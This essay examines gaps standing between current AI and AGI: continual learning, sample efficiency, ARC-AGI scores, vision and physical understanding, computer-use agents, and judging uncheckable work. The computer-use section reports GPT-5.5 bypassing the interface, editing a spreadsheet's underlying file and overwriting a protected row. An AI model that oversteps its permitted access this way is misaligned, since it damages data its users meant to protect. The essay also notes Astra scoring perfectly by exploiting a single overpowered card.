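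These models still learned through notes and summaries, so the gains did not require a method for updating weights. Epoch changed its instructions to the models in August, which makes comparisons over time less reliable. But the learning score should cancel much of that effect if both runs use the same instructions.

The highest scores are harder to interpret. According to Epoch AI's profile page for Benjamin Ou, one of the researchers behind the test, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human participant used the same card. Epoch has since banned it, because finding one trick is little evidence of whether a player can improve at the game's many smaller decisions.

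Practice beyond ten games had little effect. Epoch tried runs of 18 games and dropped them in September, partly because of the cost. This could mean models learn the easy lessons quickly and then stop, whereas people can keep improving at this game over dozens of playthroughs.

### Does the gap keep AI from replacing employees?

Patel argues from his own work that it does. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says he has probably spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to clean up transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. He rates their work five out of ten. The tasks are short and involve only text, so neither long time horizons nor poor vision can explain the result. He still pays a person to rewrite transcripts, because he cannot get a model to improve at the job and learn his preferences.

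Patel compares the problem to teaching the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing the sound and adjusting. If each student were instead sent away after the first mistake, and the next student, who had never played, were given written instructions, nobody would learn the saxophone, however good the instructions became. Patel thinks users who refine a prompt are doing much the same thing. He estimated in June 2025 that if AI progress stopped completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

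The analogy is persuasive when the model lacks the underlying skill, but weaker when the model has the skill and only needs to know what this employer wants. A professional saxophonist, for example, can read a page of instructions about how a band ends its songs and get it right the first time. Patel's transcripts seem to involve both problems, since he says the model can technically do the job but not to his taste. Better written instructions might fix part of this, but the rest might require practice.

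In a reply beneath the essay, Greenblatt accepts that learning on the job is very useful but denies that people do it in a fundamentally different way. His best guess is that a person notices when something went well or badly and then adjusts, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. He says that current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but that both differences are quantitative and shrinking.

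Greenblatt also thinks that simple fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcasting problem, but that companies haven't turned this into an easy product. Someone could test whether such training works by fine-tuning a model on a few hundred transcripts corrected by a human editor. He guesses that companies hadn't tried harder because other weaknesses were holding back most tasks, which fits the evidence on jobs of up to a few days.

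Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that continual learning is needed. He could be right if training on enough examples of a job gave a model most of what a new employee learns in the first months, and the context window held the rest. This would work best for jobs that are similar from one company to the next, and worst for jobs that depend on unwritten knowledge specific to one workplace.

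Khoja and Hiscott take a middle position, expecting one standard breakthrough to be enough. The board-game results count against it if note-taking keeps improving at its 2026 pace, because no breakthrough seems to have caused that improvement. The flat results beyond ten games support their view.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks that adding memory to a trained language model would leave a more basic fault in place. In his view, an intelligent system should learn from experience throughout its life, by pursuing a goal, acting and seeing what happens. A language model instead learns first to imitate what people have written, which shows it what a person would say but not whether an action would work.

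Catastrophic forgetting is a serious difficulty for Sutton's approach, because a system that learns continually is always at risk of losing its old skills. Recent results also favour a mixture of methods, since reasoning models came from applying reinforcement learning to models that had already learned by imitation. That success weakens the claim that imitation is a poor foundation, though Sutton may still be right about what the final system will need.

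### Observations that would separate these views

The most direct test would compare notes in a model's prompt with weight updates, using the same experience for both. Researchers could collect six months of an editor's corrections, give them to one copy of a model as well-organised notes, and train another copy on them. If the two copies did equally well on new transcripts, Amodei's position would look strong for that kind of work. If the trained copy did much better, Patel would be right that prompts cannot carry what the editor learned, and Greenblatt would be right that fine-tuning could. If a human editor hired six months earlier beat both, closing the gap would require a better method than either. Continual Learning Bench accepts any learning method, so it could host a shorter version of this test.

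A second useful observation is whether learning improves with general ability. If it does, forecasters don't need to wait for a separate breakthrough. EBR-bench suggests that it does, since learning scores rose from zero to between two and five objectives in about three months. Asawa and colleagues report less encouraging results. With the full history in context, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, compared with 16.4% for the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Those models are older than the ones in the October board-game results, so newer models could show a different pattern.

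It also matters how long a model keeps improving. In-context learning is already impressive within a session, and Astra can work out an unfamiliar ARC Prize game in about as many moves as a person. But Patel's argument is about the following months, when a good employee keeps getting better. The 2026 benchmarks cover tens of problems or ten long games, and in the one case where researchers nearly doubled the practice, the extra practice made little difference.

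So far, the measurements support Greenblatt's claim that the difference is one of degree more than they support the claim that models cannot learn after training. Continual learning is also unlikely to be the binding constraint on AI in general, because ability rose quickly on many kinds of work while weights stayed frozen. Patel's claim has not been fairly tested for jobs that depend on months of unwritten feedback. The most informative test would track an agent's performance in the same job over a hundred working days, with the model held fixed and only its memory allowed to change. If the agent stopped improving after the first week while a person kept improving, better notes would probably not be enough.

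## Learning from few examples and solving unfamiliar problems

A system that kept learning for a hundred working days might still learn very little. Suppose its weights change every night and it never forgets anything, but it needs 5,000 corrections to learn that an editor dislikes semicolons. At ten corrections a day, that takes 500 days. If it then has to learn from scratch that the same editor dislikes dashes, it will never catch up with a new hire.

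A system that learns slowly about semicolons has poor sample efficiency, meaning it gains little from each example or attempt. If it then has to start again on dashes, it also generalizes poorly, because what it learned doesn't carry over to cases unlike the ones it learned from. Continual learning doesn't guarantee good sample efficiency or generalization.

A system can also learn from few examples without being able to solve unfamiliar problems. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes EfficientZero V2, a program that averaged about 2.4 times the human benchmark on 26 Atari games after roughly two hours of play on each. But skill at one game does not give the program skill at the next. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes the same point about MuZero, an earlier program in the same family, which could play 57 Atari games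 but not a 58th.

Language models need trillions of words of training, but a trained model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. A model can therefore learn very inefficiently during training and quite efficiently within a session, and people who argue about sample efficiency are often talking about different stages.

### How large the gap with people is

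Sutskever made his claim about generalization in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. His example was a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He found it hard to reconcile this with high benchmark scores. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and said that a classmate who does well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. He also suspected that companies choose training problems that resemble the benchmarks, which would raise scores more than usefulness.

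One explanation for the difference is that evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, but not for mathematics and programming, which our distant ancestors never did. He infers that people have a better method of learning. He said he had ideas about what the method is but could not discuss them, so nobody can assess that part of his case.

Patel estimated the size of the gap in a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour encounters about 200 million words by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as many.

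*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* calls most comparisons of human and machine sample efficiency unfair, because an adult learning something new already knows a great deal. In a 2018 experiment it describes, researchers made the ladders, enemies and keys in a simple video game unrecognisable, and people's completion time rose from under two minutes to over 20. The post also estimates that by age 12, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a frontier model's training text contains.

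But the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in a comment on the post that people born deafblind can be just as intelligent as anyone else. The volume of sensory data is therefore probably not what makes people efficient learners. Byrnes also proposes a fairer comparison with a teenager learning to drive, in which a general learning program gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then 30 hours in a car. He says no existing program would become a human-level driver this way, or somebody would have done it instead of collecting billions of miles of driving data. The post's author replies that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience, would have perhaps a 60% chance.

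Larger models learn more from each word, so size might close the gap. The scaling law known as Chinchilla, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, allows a rough check:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting text, *N* is its number of weights and *D* is its number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. When a developer divides a computing budget well between model size and data, the two fractions are similar in size. Making the model infinitely large removes the first fraction, so the second can almost double without increasing the error. With the published β of 0.28, this reduces the data needed by a factor of about nine. Patel's figure is about ten, which is still far less than 50,000.

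This calculation shows only that larger versions of current models will not match people. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes sees no reason to expect the brain's learning method to follow the same law. The driving comparison clearly exaggerates the gap, but I think the gap is still large, because models already trained on most of the internet need a lot of practice to learn one more office skill.

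### Training skills in one by one

In December 2025, Patel argued from that practice that training models on particular programs would be pointless if they were about to learn such things on the job. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares paying experts for training examples to building the expert systems of earlier decades, when companies paid specialists to have their knowledge written into software. Developers now record specialists' reasoning and train a model to imitate it. Millidge takes the effort involved as a sign that models still lack the core of human learning.

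Patel's best example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel agrees, but says that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and that the biologist's next small task needs another training run, while a human assistant would need only an explanation and some practice.

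Patel himself sets out a good economic reply in his June 2026 essay. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would be useless, because one lifetime of work could never justify the training, but a model can share what it learns across billions of sessions. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* goes further, arguing that jobs could be automated rapidly even if models remained 100 times less data-efficient than people indefinitely.

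The reply depends on how often a task recurs. Suppose it costs $1 million to train a model for a task, and each use saves $10. The training pays for itself after 100,000 uses. Training a model to write spreadsheets is worthwhile because millions of people write them, but training one on a single laboratory's macrophage slides would never pay for itself. Broad training could therefore automate a large share of paid work and still leave people doing the parts that are specific to one workplace. The amount of work left to people matters more for timelines than the ratio of words read.

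Training may also cover more of those local tasks than Patel expects. If practice on a thousand varied tasks helps with a new one, a laboratory does not need to train for each task. Patel shows that companies find specialised training worthwhile, but models could still generalise to some extent. Companies might train a skill in advance because doing it once costs less than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but not for knowledge specific to one company.

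Another reply is that AI needs only enough specialised skill to do AI research, after which automated researchers could find a more efficient learning method. In December, Patel thought it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. I think this is too quick, since people can build things with abilities they lack, such as aircraft. His better argument is that automating research doesn't require teaching a model to make consultants' slides. But companies also need customers now, so training for office work is weak evidence of how soon they expect to automate their own laboratories. By June 2026, Patel was treating the question as open.

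### The computing cost of a lifetime

Greenblatt's reply to Patel's 2025 essay includes a calculation of how much a more efficient learning method might be worth. He puts the computing done by a human brain over a lifetime at perhaps $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations and expected training runs to reach $10^{27}$ soon. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{10^{27}}{3 \times 10^{23}} \approx 3{,}300$$

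One training run would therefore provide enough computing for about 3,300 human lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt argues that if developers could match the best human learners using no more computing than the brain does, existing hardware would be enough for AI far beyond human ability almost at once. He concludes that AI must either learn less from each example than people do or use more computing on each one.

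The result depends heavily on the estimate for the brain, and nobody knows how many computer operations it takes to match a neuron. Greenblatt's total corresponds to $10^{15}$ operations per second for about ten years. The table shows the result for different rates over the same period.

| Brain's operations per second | Operations in ten years | Lifetimes in one training run |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $3 \times 10^{21}$ | 330,000 |
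| $10^{15}$ | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | 3,300 |
| $10^{17}$ | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | 33 |
| $10^{19}$ | $3 \times 10^{27}$ | One third |

Sutskever suggested that neurons might compute more than people think, which would make human-like learning harder to reproduce. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites a study in which an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron, though much of that detail may be irrelevant to thought.

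The calculation also counts only what happens after birth, so it leaves out evolution. Patel argues that the human genome, at about three gigabytes, is too small to hold anything like a trained model's weights, which take terabytes. But it could hold a good learning rule and useful drives, such as curiosity, and developers would have to find substitutes for these. That search could take far more computing than one lifetime of learning.

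An AI that learns from as few examples as a human may also need more computing than a brain does. EfficientZero V2 gets more from each move by replaying old experience and by trying out possible moves inside a learned model of the game, and both take extra computing. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that most future gains will also rely on extra computing. It estimates that training AGI will take at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best consumer graphics chip, whereas Byrnes thinks one such chip might be enough.

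Even if the ratio of 3,300 is right, the result might not be far more capable than any person. A developer could train 3,300 systems, each with one person's education, or give one system 3,300 lifetimes of experience. How much more capable that one system would be depends on how the unknown method improves with more experience. We can't infer this from people, because nobody has more than one lifetime of experience.

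Finally, the calculation does not help predict when the breakthrough will come. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* quotes the objection that such estimates imply a substantial chance that developers could have trained a world-changing model with less computing than the largest run of 2019 used, about $10^{23}$ operations. If they didn't because nobody knew the method, then hardware has not been the binding constraint for years, and having more of it is no evidence that the method is near. The calculation does suggest that progress could be abrupt once someone finds the method. A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks a working prototype could reach full scale within a year, as reinforcement learning on checkable problems did in 2025.

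### What the ARC-AGI tests measure

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system acquires a new skill. He thought that most benchmarks measured skill itself, which a developer can increase with enough training data. Each ARC task is different from the others. The tasks rely on ideas that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and can block one another, and none requires language or specialist knowledge.

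In the first two tests, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces these puzzles with games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player moves by pressing one of up to six keys or selecting a cell, and has to work out the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

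The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the designers kept the games distinct. If a single program that solved two games was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. The designers also checked that a million steps of random play could not beat any level after the introductory one.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
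|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | A few minutes, 20 at most |
| Early score | About 20% (2020 contest winner) | About 3% (May 2025) | About 0.5% (March 2026) |
| Later score | 53.5% (2024 contest) | 95% (September 2026, OpenAI's figure) | 62.7% (September 2026, standard harness) |

ARC-AGI-1 lasted longest. The 2020 winner searched by brute force through combinations of handwritten operations, and making language models bigger helped little. Scores rose when systems began to adapt to each puzzle, by training briefly on its examples or by reasoning at length. (Some of the remaining failures may have come from trouble seeing the grids.)

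*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the interactive format was meant to allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn. An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many moves a system makes compared with people, so Astra's 62.7% is not the share of games it solved. Reasoning between moves does not count as a move, so the score measures how much experience a system needs but not how much computing it uses.

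Astra's results fit Greenblatt's suggestion that AI might match people's efficiency only by using more computation per example. At maximum reasoning and with its maker's context management, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline. According to ARC Prize, that run cost $17,332, while a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game. The difference is enormous, though price is only a rough measure of computation.

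### One model under two harnesses

Two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 circulated on the day of its release. OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%, while the model scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models on equal terms. The two scores come from different reasoning settings, so the full results make a better comparison.

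| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At every setting, what the model could remember between moves mattered more than how long it reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning and OpenAI's context management beat Astra with maximum reasoning and the standard harness by 34 points. On games that the model solved with both harnesses, OpenAI's context management also used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster, presumably because the model did not have to work things out again.

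Much of Astra's apparent trouble learning was therefore trouble remembering what it had learned. A person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would also play badly. In that respect, the 98.6% run is a fairer comparison with ARC Prize's human players, who kept their memories. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, where choosing what to write down is part of the problem.

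In the top row of the table, the score rose by more than 60 points even though the model's reasoning was switched off. Such a model should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, which suggests that the gain came from compressed histories rather than preserved reasoning, unless the setting leaves some reasoning in place. Running the test with each feature switched off in turn would show which one produced the gain.

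It is also unclear how much of the progress since March is due to Astra itself. TNW criticises reports, including its own, that compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. If Sol also scored above 90% with OpenAI's context management, much of what looks like a new ability to learn would be an older ability supported by better context management.

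### A new ability or a well-practised one

Companies can train for a test even when its questions are secret. A model can generate new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the correct solutions, repeating this millions of times. The secret puzzles then differ only in their details from those the model has trained on. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two tests, whether or not companies intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

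The winning entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 4 billion weights, trained partly on generated puzzles. GPT-5, a far more general model, scored lower that year, though the two may not have been tested on the same hidden puzzles. Because such practice can raise scores this much, the rise to 95% is weak evidence that models have become better at unfamiliar problems in general.

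ARC-AGI-3 is harder to dismiss because its hidden games have different rules and goals, so even a model that had practised on thousands of similar games would have to work out each new one. ARC Prize's recordings show Astra doing this. It invented a compact notation for each game and used it to track objects, rules and unfinished plans. When ARC Prize let it write programs, it built a route-finder for a maze game, then added rules for combat and moving guards as it encountered them.

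These results answer part of Chollet's objection. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued in the spring that reasoning models could automate a field only where they had enough knowledge and exact feedback, and that human reasoning has no such limit. Astra has since worked out unfamiliar rules from less experience than most people need, which shows sample efficiency within a session. But Chollet's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, while the games all have fixed rules, a definite goal and a small set of moves. Outsiders also cannot check how many similar games Astra trained on, so it is still uncertain how well it generalizes beyond them.

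Evidence from outside the ARC format is limited. Newer models improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers, but Astra relies on a single card, so its scores there are a poor guide to how well it generalizes.

OpenAI could test how much practice matters by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether they practise on ARC-like games. If both did well on ARC-AGI-3, the ability would be general. If the copy without practice scored only a few per cent, a high score would mostly reflect preparation for this kind of game.

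Patel's macrophage task would be a good test of whether the ability extends to ordinary work. Researchers could give a model 20 labelled slides and a biologist's explanation, then ask it to classify new slides from the same laboratory and from one that prepares them differently. The model's accuracy on slides from the first laboratory would measure sample efficiency, and any drop in accuracy on slides from the second would measure how poorly it generalizes. A biology student should take the same test, because some slides may be hard for anyone.

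## Vision, physical understanding and computer use

A model that failed Patel's macrophage test might have understood the biologist's explanation but been unable to see the dot clearly. Current models accept images, but they learned mostly from text and are weaker at anything that depends on shape, position or movement. Khoja and Hiscott compare older models' vision to what a person sees when glimpsing a picture for a fraction of a second, long enough to recognise the objects but not to count them.

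### Why images are harder than text

Text on the internet often spells out the reasoning behind an answer, but a video of a falling cup comes with no explanation of why it fell. Footage of impossible events is also rare. In *PhysMRV*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) suggest that models therefore learn to expect plausible events, even when a video contradicts that expectation. One model they tested called most events plausible, whatever the video showed. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that models relied more on remembered facts than on the video when asked for numerical answers about moving objects.

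Images also take more computation to process. Software cuts an image into small patches and turns each patch into a token. If a patch is 28 pixels square, a full-screen image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels becomes about 2,600 tokens, and ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second becomes nearly 800,000. Developers reduce the number of tokens by shrinking the images or skipping frames. Wang and colleagues gave their models one frame per second, so a collision that lasted half a second could fall between two frames.

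Vision models can lose fine detail when they convert a patch of an image into a token. *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test* (2025) lists eight faults in how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered a Korean university entrance exam in earth science, and five of them were errors of perception. On one question, the model confused a thin line with a thick one on a graph of wind speeds, so its later reasoning started from the wrong data.

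### Scores on space and physics

Apple's *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024) introduced the SPACE benchmark, which adapts tests that scientists use on people and animals. Many of its tasks have both text and image versions, which helps distinguish poor visual perception from poor spatial reasoning. Models from 2024 did little better than chance on several tasks that involved navigating a large space, even with a map.

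*MindCube* (2025) tests whether a model can work out a whole scene from a few photographs. In one task, described in *Geometrically-Constrained Agent for Spatial Reasoning* (2025), the model sees four views at right angles and must locate the hidden objects. Adding views between these did not help, so models seem to struggle more with combining views than with having too few.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests intuitive physics with computer-generated videos in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and it either continues straight or suddenly changes direction. Continuing straight is possible only when the path is clear, and the sudden change of direction only when the brick is there. A model therefore can't succeed by learning which movements look normal.

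| Test | GPT-4o (2024) | A 2025 model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE, part of the test | 43.8% | 70.8% (GPT-5) | 88.9% |
| MindCube | 38.8% | 59.7% (GPT-5) | Higher than both |
| IntPhys 2 (chance is 50%) | 53.8% | 55.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 96.4% |

In an internal test by the Center for AI Safety, GPT-5 closed 60% of the gap between GPT-4o and people on SPACE. On IntPhys 2, almost none of the gap closed, even though Bordes and colleagues credited each model with its best run. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues tested four openly available models, which scored 48% to 50%, and at most 54% when given written physical rules and similar examples. Those models are much weaker than the leading commercial ones, so their scores are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

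The more recent *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares two companies' newest models with older models from the same companies on multiple-choice questions about real and AI-generated videos.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the camera's movement | 38.5% | 74.0% | 47.5% | 69.5% |
| Put four frames in order | 41.3% | 82.7% | 52.0% | 90.7% |
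| Estimate relative sizes | 43.3% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Predict what happens next | 48.1% | 46.7% | 48.1% | 58.5% |
| Say what would happen if something changed | 33.6% | 44.5% | 37.0% | 49.6% |

Both companies' models improved greatly at following what a video shows but much less at prediction, where OpenAI's newer model did no better than the older one. Peng and colleagues' main results include no human scores, so it is unclear how far the models fall short of human performance. The last row is weaker evidence than the one above it because Gemini 3.1 Pro helped choose the correct answers to the "what if" questions, while the prediction questions have a real ending to check against.

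### LeCun's case for a world model

LeCun thinks this weakness will persist until researchers build a different kind of system. People can predict roughly what will happen if they push a glass towards the edge of a table, and they use such predictions to choose what to do. LeCun argues that a human-level machine also needs a learned world model that can predict the results of its actions. Without one, it could repeat what people have written about glasses but could not reliably plan how to handle a particular glass.

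He also thinks the model should predict an abstract summary of a video instead of every pixel. Predicting every pixel of a street scene requires guessing how each leaf will move, which is both impossible and useless. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts the video into a summary that can, in principle, drop the leaves and keep the position of the car. During training, the software hides part of a video and the model predicts the summary of the hidden part from the rest.

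Researchers test such a model by measuring its prediction error, which they treat as surprise:

$$S = d\big(p(f_C(x)),\, f_T(x)\big)$$

Here $f_C(x)$ is the summary of the part of video *x* that the model uses as context, *p* is the predictor, $f_T(x)$ is the summary of the part it has to predict, and *d* is the distance between the predicted summary and the actual one. An impossible event should produce a larger *S* than a possible one.

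On the original IntPhys test, which has simple scenes, Meta's V-JEPA scored 98.3% this way, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.4%. That was a striking result for LeCun's approach, but it did not carry over to the harder scenes in IntPhys 2, where V-JEPA scored 53.8%. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%, so close to Gemini's 55.6% that the difference could be chance.

Poor memory may explain part of the fall. Every scene in IntPhys 2 hides an object for a while, and some of these models process only 16 frames at a time, so they may lose information about the object before it should reappear. Training on more video does not seem to solve the problem. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports 50% for a small V-JEPA trained on recordings of children's everyday surroundings, and 52% for a V-JEPA 2 model trained on more than 10,000 times as much video.

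Prediction error, or "surprise", may also be a poor measure of these models' physical understanding. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested V-JEPA 2 on clips of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. In both settings, the model's error was higher on average when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, even though a ball can't fall through a solid platform. Repeating a single frame could also raise the error of a related model, and changing the colours throughout a clip could lower it.

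A model might still hold physical knowledge that doesn't show up in its prediction error. To check, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell possible from impossible events using only the model's internal summaries. Hristov and colleagues' probe was right 57.9% of the time with V-JEPA 2 and 49.2% with VideoMAE2, a model trained to fill in missing pixels. That result favours LeCun's view, although the two models differ in other ways too. With a more elaborate probe, *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) found almost no difference between V-JEPA 2, at 78.4%, and the original VideoMAE, at 76.5%. Every score in that comparison is a multiple of 1/51, so the gap may be a single test item.

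Researchers have tried adding other kinds of data. *Time-JEPA* (2026) combines video with physical measurements over time. It scored 57.8% on GRASP, another test of possible and impossible events, compared with 50.7% for the original V-JEPA. But further training on video alone accounted for about 4.9 points of that 7.1-point gain. The choice of procedure matters at least as much, since *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) lists V-JEPA models at 67% and 73% on GRASP.

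LeCun may be right that a machine needs a world model, but these results don't show that predicting abstract summaries is enough to produce a good one. They don't refute him either, because the models are small by commercial standards and most of these tests involve watching, whereas his proposal is mainly about acting. Hristov and colleagues found that three models trained on actions predicted worse when given the wrong action, so those models had learned something about what actions do.

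His critics reply that general-purpose models are improving without any such design. The evidence supports them on SPACE, on MindCube and on following the events in a video, but it is much weaker on prediction, the ability LeCun cares about most. Khoja and Hiscott expected general progress to improve physical understanding too. This has held for Claude, which gained ten points on Peng and colleagues' prediction questions, but not for OpenAI's model. A general model could also learn a world model during ordinary training, which would mean that LeCun had correctly identified the missing ability but that it didn't require a new architecture.

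### Operating a computer

An agent that uses a computer the way a person does has to read the screen, find the right button and click it, then repeat this hundreds of times without losing track of the job. Each part can fail separately. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites a smartphone agent that could identify the right element and still fail because it got the position slightly wrong.

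In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave reasons to expect slow progress. Nobody has a huge archive of recorded computer use to match the archive of text on the web. Processing screenshots is expensive. And an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so each costly attempt provides very little feedback for training. (He made a dated bet about one such job, preparing a small firm's taxes.)

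The hardest widely used test of computer use is *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab. Its 108 tasks include filing an expenses claim from receipts scattered across emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version of the original test.

OSWorld 2.0 has two scores, which people often confuse. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent passes, and each job has about 27. The full score, as Epoch AI explains, counts only jobs in which the agent passes every checkpoint. If the checkpoints had equal weight, an agent that passed 26 of 27 on every job would have a partial score of 96% and a full score of zero.

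| System | Partial | Full | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | XLANG Lab |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | OpenAI |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Simular, which helped create the benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

The first two rows date from the June 2026 launch. OpenAI published the figures for Sol and Astra, and the last two rows come from a table kept by Steel.dev, which also notes that OpenAI tested Astra on only part of the benchmark. The full score appears to have doubled since June, but this is uncertain because the conditions differ. Even at the highest reported score, more than half the jobs were left unfinished.

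Poor visual perception explains only some of the agents' failures at launch. In one job, a pop-up moved across the screen, and its close button had moved by the time the agent clicked. Only 11% of the jobs that take people less than half an hour were easy for the agents, partly because some required quick reactions or checking an edited video. This is one reason to doubt that time horizons measured on software tasks apply to computer use in general.

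But the lowest scores came on jobs that required keeping track of information the instructions did not state, or noticing that it had changed. In one purchasing job, messages changed the budget while the agent was working, but it kept following the old rules. GPT-5.5's partial score on jobs that demanded visual precision was 51.2%, slightly above its overall average. In XLANG Lab's breakdown by length, no model fully completed any job longer than about two and three quarter hours. Better vision alone would probably not have raised the full score by much.

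Agents can also avoid looking at the screen. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs instead of clicking. This workaround sometimes goes wrong. In the purchasing job, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. But the workaround could become more reliable without progress in vision if software companies gave agents proper text-based access to their products.

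### Which definitions of AGI require it

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI requires full marks for visual processing, so a system that could not follow simple physical events would not qualify, no matter how well it could program.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, so whether AGI requires robots depends on how much of that work is physical. If 60% of it could be done at a desk, a system could meet the definition without a robot body. If only 40% could, robots would be essential. A good world model would then be necessary but not sufficient, since somebody would still have to design robot hands that can do the work and manufacture them in large numbers. A forecast that includes physical work must therefore allow time to build the machines, even after a software breakthrough.

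The gap matters much less for definitions of AGI limited to work in text and code. A programmer's instructions, code and error messages are text, so an agent rarely needs to see anything unless it is designing something for people to look at. An automated coder could arrive while models still make elementary mistakes about falling objects.

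## Judging work that has no answer key

An automated coder can manage without good vision partly because software can test its code. There is no automatic test for whether a research question was worth asking. Editing, management and much other well-paid work also lack such a test, which is a reason to expect AI to improve at them more slowly than at mathematics and code.

### Why checkable skills should grow fastest

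Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt. In mathematics and programming, a program can do the scoring, so a laboratory can collect millions of scores. If training instead required scores for a million research papers, and an expert spent three hours on each, the reading would take three million hours, or a year's work for about 1,500 people.

Experts also disagree about which research is good. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A model trained on such decisions would learn partly from random differences between reviewers.

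A job can have both checkable and uncheckable parts. Tests can show that code works, but not that another engineer will find it easy to understand and build on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that many of the company's staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026. If they are right, the less checkable skill lagged, as the argument implies, but then caught up quickly.

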